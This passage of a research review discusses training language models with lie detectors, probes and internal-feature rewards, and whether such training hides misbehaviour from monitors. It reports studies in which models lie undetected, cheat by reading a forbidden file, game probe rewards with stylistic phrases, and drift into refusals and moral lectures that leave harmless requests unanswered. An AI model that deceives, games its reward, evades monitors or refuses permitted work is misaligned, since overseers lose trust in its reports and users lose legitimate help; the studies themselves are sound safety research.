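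SOLiD has a clearer advantage when lies are rare. Suppose 10% of answers are lies, and the developer trains the probe on only 300 lies, giving it a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. SOLiD then needs 18,000 trusted labels, and the average lie earns −0.4 points. The same number of random checks would cover only 15% of the answers, and the average lie would earn 1.55 points, more than the truth. (These averages follow from the formula. The paper prints different ones, but they lead to the same conclusions.) The experiments therefore tested SOLiD on a dataset where it saves the least expert time.

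### Doing without trusted labellers

A variant called SOLiD-Defer needs trusted labellers only to train the probe. After that, every flagged answer gets −1 point, whether or not it is a lie. In the DolusChat example, this saves all 48,600 checks of flagged answers.

The two versions differ only in how they treat honest answers flagged by mistake. In standard SOLiD, a trusted labeller still gives such an answer its 1 point, so the mistake wastes time but doesn't distort the preferences. In SOLiD-Defer, the answer is penalized as if it were a lie. If the lie in the same pair is also flagged, the two answers are equally likely to be preferred, and if it isn't flagged, the lie is preferred 95% of the time.

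In Cundy and Gleave's first test of this variant, deception rose again at very high detection rates, where false alarms become common. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this rise in their tests, where SOLiD-Defer gave results similar to the standard version, with about 10–20% undetected deception when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. The method still worked with a poorly matched detector that wrongly flagged about half of all honest answers.

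This may be because the labels still favour the truth, even though they are much noisier. If the detector caught 99% of lies and flagged half of the honest answers at random, lies would win about 31% of comparisons under SOLiD-Defer, compared with 13% under standard SOLiD. This estimate may be too optimistic for real data, where mistakes aren't random. If the detector tended to flag honest answers that deliver bad news, for example, training could teach the model to avoid giving bad news.

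DolusChat isn't suited to measuring that kind of damage. Every comparison in it pairs a truth with a lie, while most real comparisons are between two honest answers of different quality. Penalizing the better one because of a false alarm would make the model less useful, even if its rate of deception stayed the same.

### False alarms on unfamiliar data

A developer may have no labelled lies from the conversations used in training, so the probe has to learn from another dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried MASK, which contains about 1,000 examples in which the instructions pressure the model to lie, and TrueFalseFacts, which contains 612 simple statements, half of them false. Detectors trained on these datasets led to about as much undetected deception as detectors trained on DolusChat, but they flagged many more honest answers.

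The table uses the false positive rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues give for detectors that catch 90% of lies. The third column shows how many of 50,000 honest answers each detector would flag. The last column shows what share of the flagged answers would be lies if 1,000 lies were mixed in with the honest answers and the detector caught 900 of them.

| Detector's training data and model | False positive rate | Honest answers flagged | Flags that are correct |
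|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat, Llama | 0.3% | 150 | 86% |
| DolusChat, Qwen | 1.9% | 950 | 49% |
| MASK, Llama | 3.7% | 1,850 | 33% |
| TrueFalseFacts, Llama | 14% | 7,000 | 11% |
| MASK, Qwen | 43–67% | 21,500–33,500 | 3–4% |

With the best detector, the experts would read 1,050 answers to find 900 lies. With the worst, they would read 34,400 to find the same 900, because it also flags about two-thirds of the honest answers. The second and fifth rows cover the same family of models, so the difference between them comes from the detector's training data.

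A similar problem arose when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on answers written by other models but fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on its own answers. At high detection rates, the detector flagged more than half of the honest answers. Training it on Llama's own answers largely fixed this.

That remedy requires examples of the model lying, and models don't often lie without a reason. The team mostly got its examples by telling the model to be deceptive. The resulting detector worked well on instructed lies, but it flagged only 9% of the lies that the 8-billion-parameter model told without instruction, and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. These lies were subtler, and some revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did, so a few may not really be lies. Still, uninstructed lies are the ones a developer most needs to catch, and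 a true positive rate of 99% on DolusChat is little evidence of how well a detector would catch them.

Training a detector on more kinds of lie may not be enough to make it recognize new kinds. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned language models to say whether they had lied, using the models' own lies as training data. On kinds of lie included in the training, the detectors ranked a random lie above a random honest answer about 95% of the time. On new kinds, they did so only 70–75% of the time, and combining several datasets didn't help. These detectors weren't probes, so the result may not carry over to SOLiD, but it suggests that a detector can learn to recognize particular kinds of lie without learning to recognize lying in general.

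### Would reading the text work as well?

In DolusChat, the background facts always show which answer is the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor reading the text could easily spot the lie and would do better than their probes on this dataset. The experiments therefore show that a detector can improve preference labels, but not that the detector needs access to the model's activations. The same procedure might work better with a language model reading the conversations in place of the probes.

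*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes the same problem, that access to a model's internals has helped less than hoped wherever the transcript already settles the answer. It describes a sensible measure from Parrack and colleagues, who judge a probe by how much a text monitor improves when it is also given the probe's scores, so an accurate probe can still add nothing.

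Showing that internals are needed requires lies that the text doesn't reveal. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It compares two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though one of them has it and is lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguishes the two denials. A probe that reads several layers gave the lie a higher score than the honest denial 99.5% of the time. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The probe had learned from about 153,000 transcripts about other subjects, so it hadn't just memorized which model was which.

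Earlier results were less promising. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) tested four detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. For the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on instructed lies to 0.50–0.65 (0.5 is chance) on these models. A judge that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. *Telling FIBS* reports that its probes work well in the same setting, so better training data and a more complex probe may have solved much of the problem.

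A probe could be worth using even where a text monitor works, because it costs less to run. In a test of spotting sabotage by AI agents, the best probe in *Telling FIBS* ranked a harmful step above a harmless one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that was given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The probe is also orders of magnitude cheaper, which might matter more than the extra percentage point to someone labelling hundreds of thousands of answers.

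None of these detection results came from preference training. SOLiD would also be harder to use on lies that the text doesn't reveal, because a trusted labeller who reads a denial can't tell whether it is true either. A probe has the most to add in these cases, but an expert can do the least to correct it. The developer would need other evidence, such as records of how the model was trained, or would have to accept the probe's classification, as in SOLiD-Defer.

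Researchers could get around this by planting a hidden goal in a model, so that they know the truth. They would train copies of the model on preference labels, using a text monitor, a probe, or both to choose which labels experts check, with the same number of checks in each case. They would then ask the trained copies about the goal. If only the copies trained with the probe reported it, that would be strong evidence that access to internals was needed. Researchers would also have to train a model without the goal in the same way, to make sure that it still correctly answers that it has none.

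## Using a model's internal features as the reward

A probe's score can also be used as the reward, in place of a reward model trained on comparisons. SOLiD, by contrast, uses a probe only to choose which labels to check, and reward shaping only adjusts a reward that comes mainly from elsewhere. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tried using probe scores as the reward, a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact.

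Rewarding factual accuracy takes a lot of work because someone has to check every claim. A large model with web search can check them, but reinforcement learning needs millions of judgements. Prasad and colleagues had a large model check a fixed set of claims, trained probes to predict its judgements from a smaller model's activations, and used the probes for all later judgements.

### From a false claim to a reward

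The smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, answered about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro then searched the web to check about 5 million claims in the answers and found 23% of them unsupported.

Four probes are trained on Gemini's labels. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates how likely the claim is to be false. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the policy receives the claim again in a separate context and can keep, correct or retract it. The third probe scores attempts at correction, and the fourth scores attempts at retraction. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

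During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the starting Gemma as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activations instead, the policy might learn to change those without changing what it writes. Because the copy is frozen, identical texts always get the same score, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different.

The probe score isn't quite the whole reward. The frozen Gemma also judges each attempt in words, and attempts that are unreadable or too vague earn nothing or a small penalty. A further rule deals with retractions, which are easier than corrections because the model doesn't need to know the right answer. If p is the probe's score, then roughly

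reward for a correction = p

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (p − λ)

where λ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the attempts. With λ = 0.1, a score of 0.8 earns 0.8 points for a correction but only about 0.46 for a retraction. Retractions did take over at first. After 60 training steps, the policy was retracting 50% of the false claims that the probes had caught and successfully correcting only 3%. By the end, at step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

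### Where the 58% comes from

On 999 test questions, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. An answer from the original Gemma contained about 17.5 false claims out of 64. Training alone reduced this by 10%, to 15.8. The reward covered only attempts to repair flagged claims, so this improvement in ordinary writing is a side effect.

Placing each correction or retraction directly after the false claim, before the model continued its answer, reduced false claims by another 35 percentage points, to about 9.6 per answer. The model no longer builds on an early mistake, and having its own corrections in context may also make it more careful.

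The last 13 points come directly from the model's corrections and retractions, minus the harm done when it withdraws a true claim. A false claim therefore counts as resolved if the model takes it back in the next sentence, even though the reader still sees it.

| Setup | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, corrections placed in the text | 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on the labelled attempts, corrections placed in the text | 39% |
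| Model trained with RLFR, corrections kept separate | 31% |
| Model trained with RLFR, corrections placed in the text | about 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 attempts | 58% |

More than half of the headline result requires no feature reward, because monitoring the untrained model with the probes and inserting its corrections already gives 31%. Using the probes as a reward adds about 26 points. It also beats fine-tuning on the labelled attempts by about 17 points, although Prasad and colleagues evaluated only one fine-tuning run.

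On validation data, the probe that detects false claims scored a random false claim above a random true one 94% of the time. In the running system, 85% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 56% of the false claims, so many errors never reached the stage where the model could correct them.

Training also made the model less likely to keep a true claim when the probes wrongly flagged it, which happened about once per answer. The untrained model kept its claim in roughly 38% of these cases, while the trained one almost never did. The reward probably caused this, because the probes that score attempts were trained only on attempts to repair false claims, and the reward rules offer nothing for keeping a claim. In about 3% of answers, mistaken corrections disrupted the text. In one answer about a real US court case, the model began well, then wrote that it had never heard of the case, and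 from then on kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

Gemini supplied the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic error in its judgements could raise both the reward and the measured success. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

Other abilities changed little. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and scores on the other nine benchmarks moved by a point or less. However, some of these tests could hardly have detected damage. For example, the original Gemma scored only 23.3 in the team's setup on a mathematics benchmark where its developers report 83.8. In a blind comparison of ordinary answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 cases.

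### Cost and the model's own judgement

Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps cost $3,818 with the probes and would have cost $344,064 with Gemini. The Gemini figure is based on 32,768 attempts per step, at $35 per thousand web searches. The comparison excludes the cost of having Gemini grade about 660,000 attempts to train the reward probes, which would be about $23,000 at the same price. Including this cost reduces the saving on a single run from about ninetyfold to about thirteenfold, though the saving grows if a developer reuses the probes.

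A simpler alternative would be to ask Gemma to grade its own attempts. The team had the untrained model write 256 attempts for each flagged claim and compared two ways of choosing among them. A single attempt resolved about 17% of the false claims. Choosing by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10 raised this to 22%, and choosing by the probes raised it to 34%. The gap between the two methods is given as nearly 15 points in the paper's text but about 13 in its results table. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's ratings hallucinated more than before.

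Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations rank the attempts well even though Gemma can't express that ranking in words. Goodfire's companion article, *Features as Rewards*, suggests why a model might not use the information it encodes. The model may be uncertain whether the task calls for facts or for invention, as fiction does, or earlier training may have rewarded confident answers. But the comparison favours the probes because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's verdicts, while Gemma had only a prompt. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same verdicts to grade in words would show how much of the probes' better performance comes from reading activations.

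The team also tested whether the reward probes work on the trained model's own activations, which would save a developer from running two models. The trained model wrote 32 attempts per flagged claim, and the probes helped to choose one. The chosen attempt succeeded about 55% of the time whether the probes read the trained model or the frozen one. This test is not very demanding, because a single attempt from the trained model already succeeded 52% of the time, so even a badly damaged probe might have lowered the success rate by only a few points. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

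### When the reward rises but success doesn't

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used SAE features as a reward for a simulated robot controlled by a model called Octo-Base. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Some of the model's features tracked the task and its phases, and these were associated with success in a small pilot. The experiment involved no training. At each point the model proposed several short sequences of movements, and the system picked the one with the highest feature reward.

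The selected movements had much higher rewards than randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed the task in only one of four trials. Choosing at random, or by random features, did just as well. Octo-Base on its own succeeded in all four trials, so the reward could not have improved on it. The researchers' handwritten sampling procedure, the fairer comparison, succeeded in three. Four trials are too few to measure precisely how harmful the method is, but they do show that a feature can be easy to maximize and still be useless as a reward.

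The most obvious difference from RLFR is the training objective. Goodfire trained its reward probes on several hundred thousand examples of the outcome it wanted, a successful correction or retraction. The SAE was trained to reconstruct the robot model's activations, and its features were linked to success afterwards, from a small sample. A feature can be active during successful movements without indicating which of several movements will succeed.

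Even a probe that predicts correctness accurately can fail as a reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe on the model's activations ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 98% of the time, and using it to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. But when they made the probe's score the only reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the share of correct solutions fell from 57% to 32%.

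The probe had partly learned to recognize a style. Correct solutions contained phrases such as "step by step" and "this works" more often than incorrect ones, so the policy could raise its score just by using these phrases. After a second run from an earlier checkpoint, every solution contained at least three of seven such markers, compared with 15% of solutions from the model trained on correctness. One solution from the second run gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84, for a target of 25.

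Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check, so that a wrong solution could earn at most 0.1 points. This doesn't help with open-ended tasks, which have no exact check.

Several things may have protected RLFR from the same failure. Gemma wrote all the labelled attempts from the same instructions, and 73% of its attempted corrections failed to fix the error. The probes were therefore trained on many failures that looked like corrections, which makes style a poor guide to success. RLFR also had the extra judgements in words and a KL penalty with a coefficient twenty times larger. Its probes always read the original model, whereas the Stanford team regularly switched their probe to the latest version of the policy. Nobody has removed these protections one at a time, so it's unclear which ones matter.

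### Reward models as probes

Using a model's internal features as the reward may be less new than it sounds. A commenter on the online post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* observes that a reward model with a linear last layer is "basically just a probe" on the final activations. Developers have trained against such models for years without obvious damage to interpretability.

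Some reward models are literally probes on a frozen model's activations. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) freezes a small Gemma model and trains only a weighted sum of its 2,048 final activations plus a constant, for a total of 2,049 parameters. But training a reward model usually changes the whole network, so the activations themselves adapt to predicting preferences, whereas a probe can only use what the model already represents.

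Prasad and colleagues argue that this restriction is an advantage, because a large reward model can fit limited data in many ways, some of which fail on new answers, while a small probe on existing features can fit it in fewer ways. But their own probes aren't especially small, since they combine activations from many tokens and have millions of weights. The Stanford project's linear probe was about as simple as a probe can be, and it still learned the wrong pattern.

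In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare probes directly with an ordinary reward model. They first trained a Qwen3 model as a reward model on about 95,000 preference pairs and froze it. They then trained five linear probes on its activations to predict scores for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. Two larger language models had scored the answers in 9,400 pairs on these criteria. The reward is the average of the five predictions. The table gives the average result on four benchmarks for the 8-billion-parameter model.

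| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Five probes reading six layers | 68.1% |
| Five probes reading only the last layer | 67.9% |
| One probe trained on the average of the five scores | 67.0% |
| Five probes on a Qwen3 model without the preference training | 66.0% |
| The ordinary reward model | 62.5% |

Reading earlier layers adds only 0.2 points, so in this setting an ordinary reward model loses little by reading the last one. Even probes on a model never trained as a reward model beat the ordinary reward model by 3.5 points. But all the probes were trained on the larger models' detailed scores, while the ordinary reward model was trained only on which answer won, so we can't tell from the table whether probes would still be better if both were trained on the same labels.

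The practical differences are therefore in the labels and in how much of the network can change during training. Training RLFR's probes does not change the model, and the probes predict something narrower than an overall preference, such as whether a correction fixed a particular error. Neither difference guarantees that a person can tell what the score depends on.

### Interpretation or a cheaper copy of the grader

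Prasad and colleagues say they train probes to imitate an expensive grader at lower cost. Other recent work does the same with different graders. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains probes on a frozen small model to predict whether GPT-4o would mark an answer as meeting a written criterion. The labels cost $14.53, and the probes then supply the reward. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a frozen probe trained on a teacher model's verdicts to reward a second model, which judges answers in words, when its verdict on each criterion matches the probe's. In both cases the activations are a convenient input, and the researchers don't need to know what the model represents.

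RLFR's probes can't fully copy their grader, Gemini, because Gemini could search the web and they can't. They have to predict Gemini's verdict from what Gemma has learned. If Gemma is uncertain about a date, its activations may reveal this. If it has confidently learned the wrong date, the probes will probably score it as correct. If this account is right, the reward mainly trains Gemma to act on uncertainty it already represents. That would be interpretation in a useful sense, because the score would depend on what Gemma represents as well as on how Gemini grades.

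The evidence for this account is incomplete. Prasad and colleagues treat a probe's output as Gemma's own degree of belief, partly because the scores match how often Gemini finds the claims false. This match shows that the probe predicts Gemini's labels well, but it doesn't show that the scores are Gemma's beliefs or that Gemma uses the same information when it writes.

One could test the account by training the same probes on another model that has about as much factual knowledge as Gemma but is uncertain about different facts. If the reward depends on Gemma's own uncertainty, probes on Gemma should predict Gemma's errors better than probes on the other model do. If both sets predict them equally well, the probes are probably detecting claims that any model would be uncertain about, such as exact dates for obscure people. A text classifier trained on the same labels would show whether the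 wording of a claim is enough to predict the verdict.

A reading that exposed a mistake in the labels would also count as interpretation. Suppose a probe for successful corrections responded mostly to an apologetic tone. A developer who discovered this could change the probe or the labels before training, which would be harder with an unexplained score. Prasad and colleagues examined which words the probes attend to, and found that they attend to names and relations in successful attempts and more to punctuation in one failed correction. The check was coarse, and the team didn't use it to change the reward.

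A probe can also respond to qualities other than the one it is named for. When Wang, Wu and colleagues had answers rewritten to be less clear, the clarity score fell by 0.93 points on its five-point scale, and the score for following instructions fell by 0.86. A developer who used the instruction-following score as a reward would therefore have rewarded clarity almost as much as if they had used the clarity score.

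### Preferences that nobody can state

People can often recognize a better answer without being able to say why. Preference-based alignment already relies on this, since the dataset in the late-assignment example records only the labeller's choice. A probe trained on such choices could learn a preference that the labellers never stated, as a reward model can. It might need fewer choices than a reward model if the model being probed already represents the relevant quality.

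RLFR didn't test this, because Gemini judged corrections by written rules that defined a good one. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* comes a little closer. Its test set includes 1,000 pairs of answers from educational applications, and professional teachers chose the better answer in each pair. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with them 64.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the best of the other reward models. But its probes had learned from written criteria, not from the teachers. The model disagreed with more than a third of the teachers' choices, and some of those choices may reflect a preference that the criteria leave out.

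A direct test would be to collect a few hundred choices from the same teachers and build three rewards from them: a probe on a frozen model, an ordinary reward model, and a language model that grades by principles extracted from the choices. A policy trained on each reward would then write new lessons for the teachers to compare. If the teachers preferred the lessons from the policy trained on the probe, the activations would have carried information that wasn't in the written principles and that the ordinary reward model couldn't learn from so few examples.

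Some preferences are about how a model reaches an answer rather than the answer itself. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that a model's internals might make it easier to specify that the model should act for the right reasons, or that it shouldn't behave well only because it knows it is being watched. A grader who sees only the text can't reliably reward this, because two models can write the same sentence for different reasons.

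RLFR's frozen reader can't reward the policy's reasons because it receives only the text. The probe would have to read the policy's own activations, and the policy could then learn to change those activations instead of its reasons. The developer would also need labelled examples of good and bad reasons, which might have to come from models with planted motives.

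## Checking that a reading still works after training on it

To reward a model for its reasons, a developer would train on the same activations they would later examine to check whether the training had worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". He explained that training against a detector of misaligned thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces misaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Both lower the detector's score, so the training rewards both.

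Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turns this argument into a rule that researchers should train only on a model's output, and save their analysis of how the model produced it for catching misbehaviour. The analysis is then a held-out reading. Because it played no part in training, the model can't have learned to satisfy it.

### What a held-out test is worth

Suppose that 60% of a developer's training runs produce a sound model, 30% produce a bad model that the detector catches, and 10% produce a bad model that it misses. With no detector, the developer has a 40% chance of releasing a bad model. If the developer uses the detector as a final test and discards the models it catches, the chance falls to 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. A developer who trains on the detector gives up that test, so to do better, the training has to bring the share of bad models below 14%.

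Training on the detector would presumably turn some of the detectably bad 30% into sound models and the rest into models the detector misses. If m is the share that it misses, the final share of bad models is 0.1 + 0.3m, which is below 14% only if m is less than 1/7. The training therefore has to fix more than six in seven of the models that the test would have caught. More generally, if the detector would catch a share d of all runs and miss a share u that are bad, training on it is better when

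m < u / (1 − d)

The right-hand side is the share of bad models among those that pass the test, so a better test leaves less room for error in training. If the detector caught bad models in 39% of runs and missed them in 1%, m would have to be below 1.6%.

Keeping a second detector for the final test helps both developers. Suppose it catches half of the bad models that remain. The developer who trained on neither detector ends with 7.7% bad models. One who trained on the first detector with m = 0.3 would go from 19% to 10.5%. The break-even value of m is still 1/7, as long as the second detector catches the same share of bad models for both developers.

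The calculation favours the test by assuming that the developer can replace a discarded model with one from an independent run. Frontier runs are expensive, so a developer whose model fails is more likely to adjust the data or the reward and continue training. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count such adjustments among the indirect pressures that can already make models harder to monitor. If the developer uses a reading to decide which adjustments to keep, that reading is no longer fully held out.

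There is some reason to expect m to be small when training only selects among answers the model has already written. Suppose half of 1,000 answers cheat, and a detector flags 95% of the cheats and no honest answers. Only 25 of the 525 answers that pass are cheats, so training mostly reinforces honest answers. But as training removes the kinds of cheats the detector catches, the kinds it misses become a larger share of the cheats that remain. If those also get higher reward than honest answers, training can eventually favor them, as it sometimes did with undetected lies in SOLiD.

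### Arguments for training on internals anyway

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind separates several methods that critics tend to treat as one. A developer can add a probe's score to the loss and compute gradients through the probe, which show how to change the weights to lower the score. The developer can instead use the score only as a reward, so that training reinforces answers that scored well but no gradient from the probe shows how to change the activations. Steering and concept ablation change the activations during training. The developer can also regularly retrain the probe while using any of these methods.

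Nanda mainly argues that all training optimizes a proxy for what the developer wants. Researchers accept this when the proxy measures a model's answers, object when it measures the written reasoning, and have mostly ignored proxies that measure the internals. Nanda sees no reason in principle to treat internals differently, and thinks whether to train on them depends on facts that nobody has established yet.

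One critic in the comments replies that a developer who trains on answers can still check the reasoning and activations that led to them, whereas one who trains on activations and then sees no bad behaviour has nothing earlier to check. Nanda answers that internals do not break or survive as a whole. If simple probes fail, more flexible probes may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

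Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools in training and reserving others for a final audit. The training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while the audit happens once and can use slower, more thorough methods. The company admits that this is hypothetical and that tools which share an assumption about how models represent concepts could fail together. Nanda agrees with Goodfire that a correction shouldn't work against what the model learns from the data. The correction has to be extremely robust if the model can do well only by defeating it, but a weaker one may be enough if the model can do equally well by behaving as intended.

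Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models but not about every possible learning system. Byrnes uses human compassion as an example. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read beliefs and turn them into reward. Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently, so the reward changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs it depends on.

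In a footnote added later, Byrnes concedes that this protection is incomplete. If the system already has a deceptive plan that the detector misses, and tries it by chance, the reward will still strengthen that plan. Language models also have no known division between the weights that store beliefs and those that store desires. A commenter suggests applying the reward's updates only to the weights responsible for desires, but says such weights may not exist. RLFR achieves part of this separation more simply by using a frozen reader, so training can't change the model that computes the score.

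The critics also disagree with Nanda about who should bear the burden of proof. One critic expects companies to adopt any useful technique until someone shows that it hides bad behaviour, and thinks companies should have to show beforehand that it doesn't. Nanda thinks outside researchers can easily test whether a technique hides bad behaviour, and wants more of these tests. The argument was still going in July 2026, when a post titled *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* appeared.

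### What happened to the probes

Some models trained against a detector have kept the bad behaviour but stopped triggering the detector, while others have improved and remained readable. Libon and colleagues (2026) got their good results in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* by updating the probes after every training step. Nanda had worried about this practice in particular, because it might eventually produce a model that no probe can read.

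Libon and colleagues used the probes as the only alignment signal, together with a KL penalty. On prompts that pressure a model to lie, the honesty score of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of probes, with no loss of general ability. New linear probes trained on the finished models ranked a dishonest answer above an honest one 98–99% of the time, about as often as before training. For harmfulness, the figure was 85–90%, compared with 88–89% for the starting models. They note that these results agree with an earlier study of toxicity, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025).

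As a side effect of the harmfulness training, the models also almost never refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model described a "bomb dish" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from the Mistral model, were broken text. The probes still worked, but a developer wouldn't have wanted this behaviour.

Fel and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, compared this method with others. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B. Its last column gives the share of cases in which a probe trained before the intervention still ranked a harmful answer above a safe one.

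| Training | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Harmless requests answered | Original probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 87% |
| DPO on a judge's preferences | 0.25 | 92% | 86% |
| Gradients through an updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 64% |
| Reward from a frozen copy's activations | 0.01 | 80% | 84% |

The damage to the original probe seems to come from the gradients. When the team used the same kind of probe score only as a reward, the original probe stayed at 84–86%, compared with 87% after training with no penalty for harm. A new linear probe reached 84–86% even in the models trained with gradients. The team ran each setting only once, but the pattern also appeared in a different experiment with three runs per method.

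In that experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to find an arithmetic expression equal to a target number and could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target. An honest policy could earn the same reward, because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. This is the favourable case that Nanda and Goodfire describe. Ordinary reinforcement learning drove cheating to 100%, while every version that penalized the probe's score nearly eliminated it. When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, barely better than chance. In the other versions it stayed at 87–90%. New probes reached 97–98% in every case.

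After longer training, with 400 gradient updates through the probe, Mistral's original harmfulness probe was correct only 30% of the time, so it usually ranked safe answers as more harmful. When the reward came from a frozen copy, the probe was still correct 85% of the time. But checking only the probe would have missed that the answers had deteriorated into long moral lectures or strings of refusals, and that the model answered only 40% of harmless requests.

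Retraining the probe didn't make harmfulness unreadable in these language models. But Fel and colleagues produced something close to what Nanda feared in a toy network by repeatedly locating and removing an unwanted concept during training. When they did this at least every ten steps, a new linear probe found almost nothing, but a more flexible probe still recovered the concept almost perfectly, and the network still used it. This was a single run, but it is a good reason to include a flexible probe among the checks.

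### A test during DPO

The experiment most relevant to preference training builds on the earlier finding that DPO on neutral-looking data such as Dolci can make a model more sycophantic. Fel and colleagues measured how often Olmo models changed their answer to a factual question after the user objected, then tried to keep DPO from increasing this rate.

Their method penalizes the model for relying on sycophancy. For each answer, they took the slope of the preference margin along a sycophancy direction and multiplied it by how far the activations lay in that direction. They added the square of the product to the DPO loss. If the slope is 0.5 and the activations lie 2 units along the direction, the product and the penalty are both 1. If training halves the slope, the product falls to 0.5 and the penalty to 0.25. The model can still represent sycophancy without penalty if the representation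 doesn't affect which answer it favours.

In three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO and preserved the benchmark gains that DPO normally brings. On the 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the data, reward shaping and inoculation prompting did little better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy but loses some of DPO's benefits. A likely reason is that the first three methods depend on identifying sycophancy in particular answers, and a judge model found it in fewer than 1% of the training pairs.

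The original sycophancy probe's score fell from 98% to 93%, while a new probe had a perfect score throughout. But this test was very easy. The sycophantic replies began with phrases such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" and the others with phrases such as "I disagree", so a keyword search could have told them apart.

The other tests have a related weakness, because they didn't use the trained model's own output. The harmfulness probes were tested on a fixed collection of labelled answers, and the cheating probes on transcripts from the untrained model. The results show that a trained model still represents harm or cheating when it processes an example written by another model, but not that a probe would detect either in the trained model's own behaviour, which is what an audit is for. Testing that would require collecting the trained model's remaining bad answers, labelling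 them by other means and checking whether the new probe detects them.

### Probes also degrade under ordinary training

A probe can fail after training even if nobody trained against it, so a failure doesn't by itself show that the model learned to avoid detection. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again. When the weights were stored less precisely to save memory, a probe's ranking accuracy fell by five percentage points or more in only 1.9% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, it fell by that much in 43% of cases.

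How often probes had a large drop in accuracy depended on what they detected. Across all the updates, this happened in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models usually still represented the concept. Duan recommends rechecking probes by default after any fine-tuning.

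Tsatsos (2026) reports much better results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to chat and reasoning models built from those bases. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but ranking accuracy changed by no more than about three percentage points on the main test. These results are easier to reconcile with Duan's than they seem, because Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and similar-sounding harmless ones, and Duan used it for the most stable of the four kinds of probe. Tsatsos also chose the best layers for the task, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers.

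How well a probe works after training can also depend on where in the text it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions, using probes for who wrote a text. Probes that read the text itself transferred with little loss. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained and tested on the same version did worse after post-training in four of six model families. A developer checking a preference usually cares most about the point where the model chooses its answer, and good results elsewhere in the text may overstate how well a probe works there.

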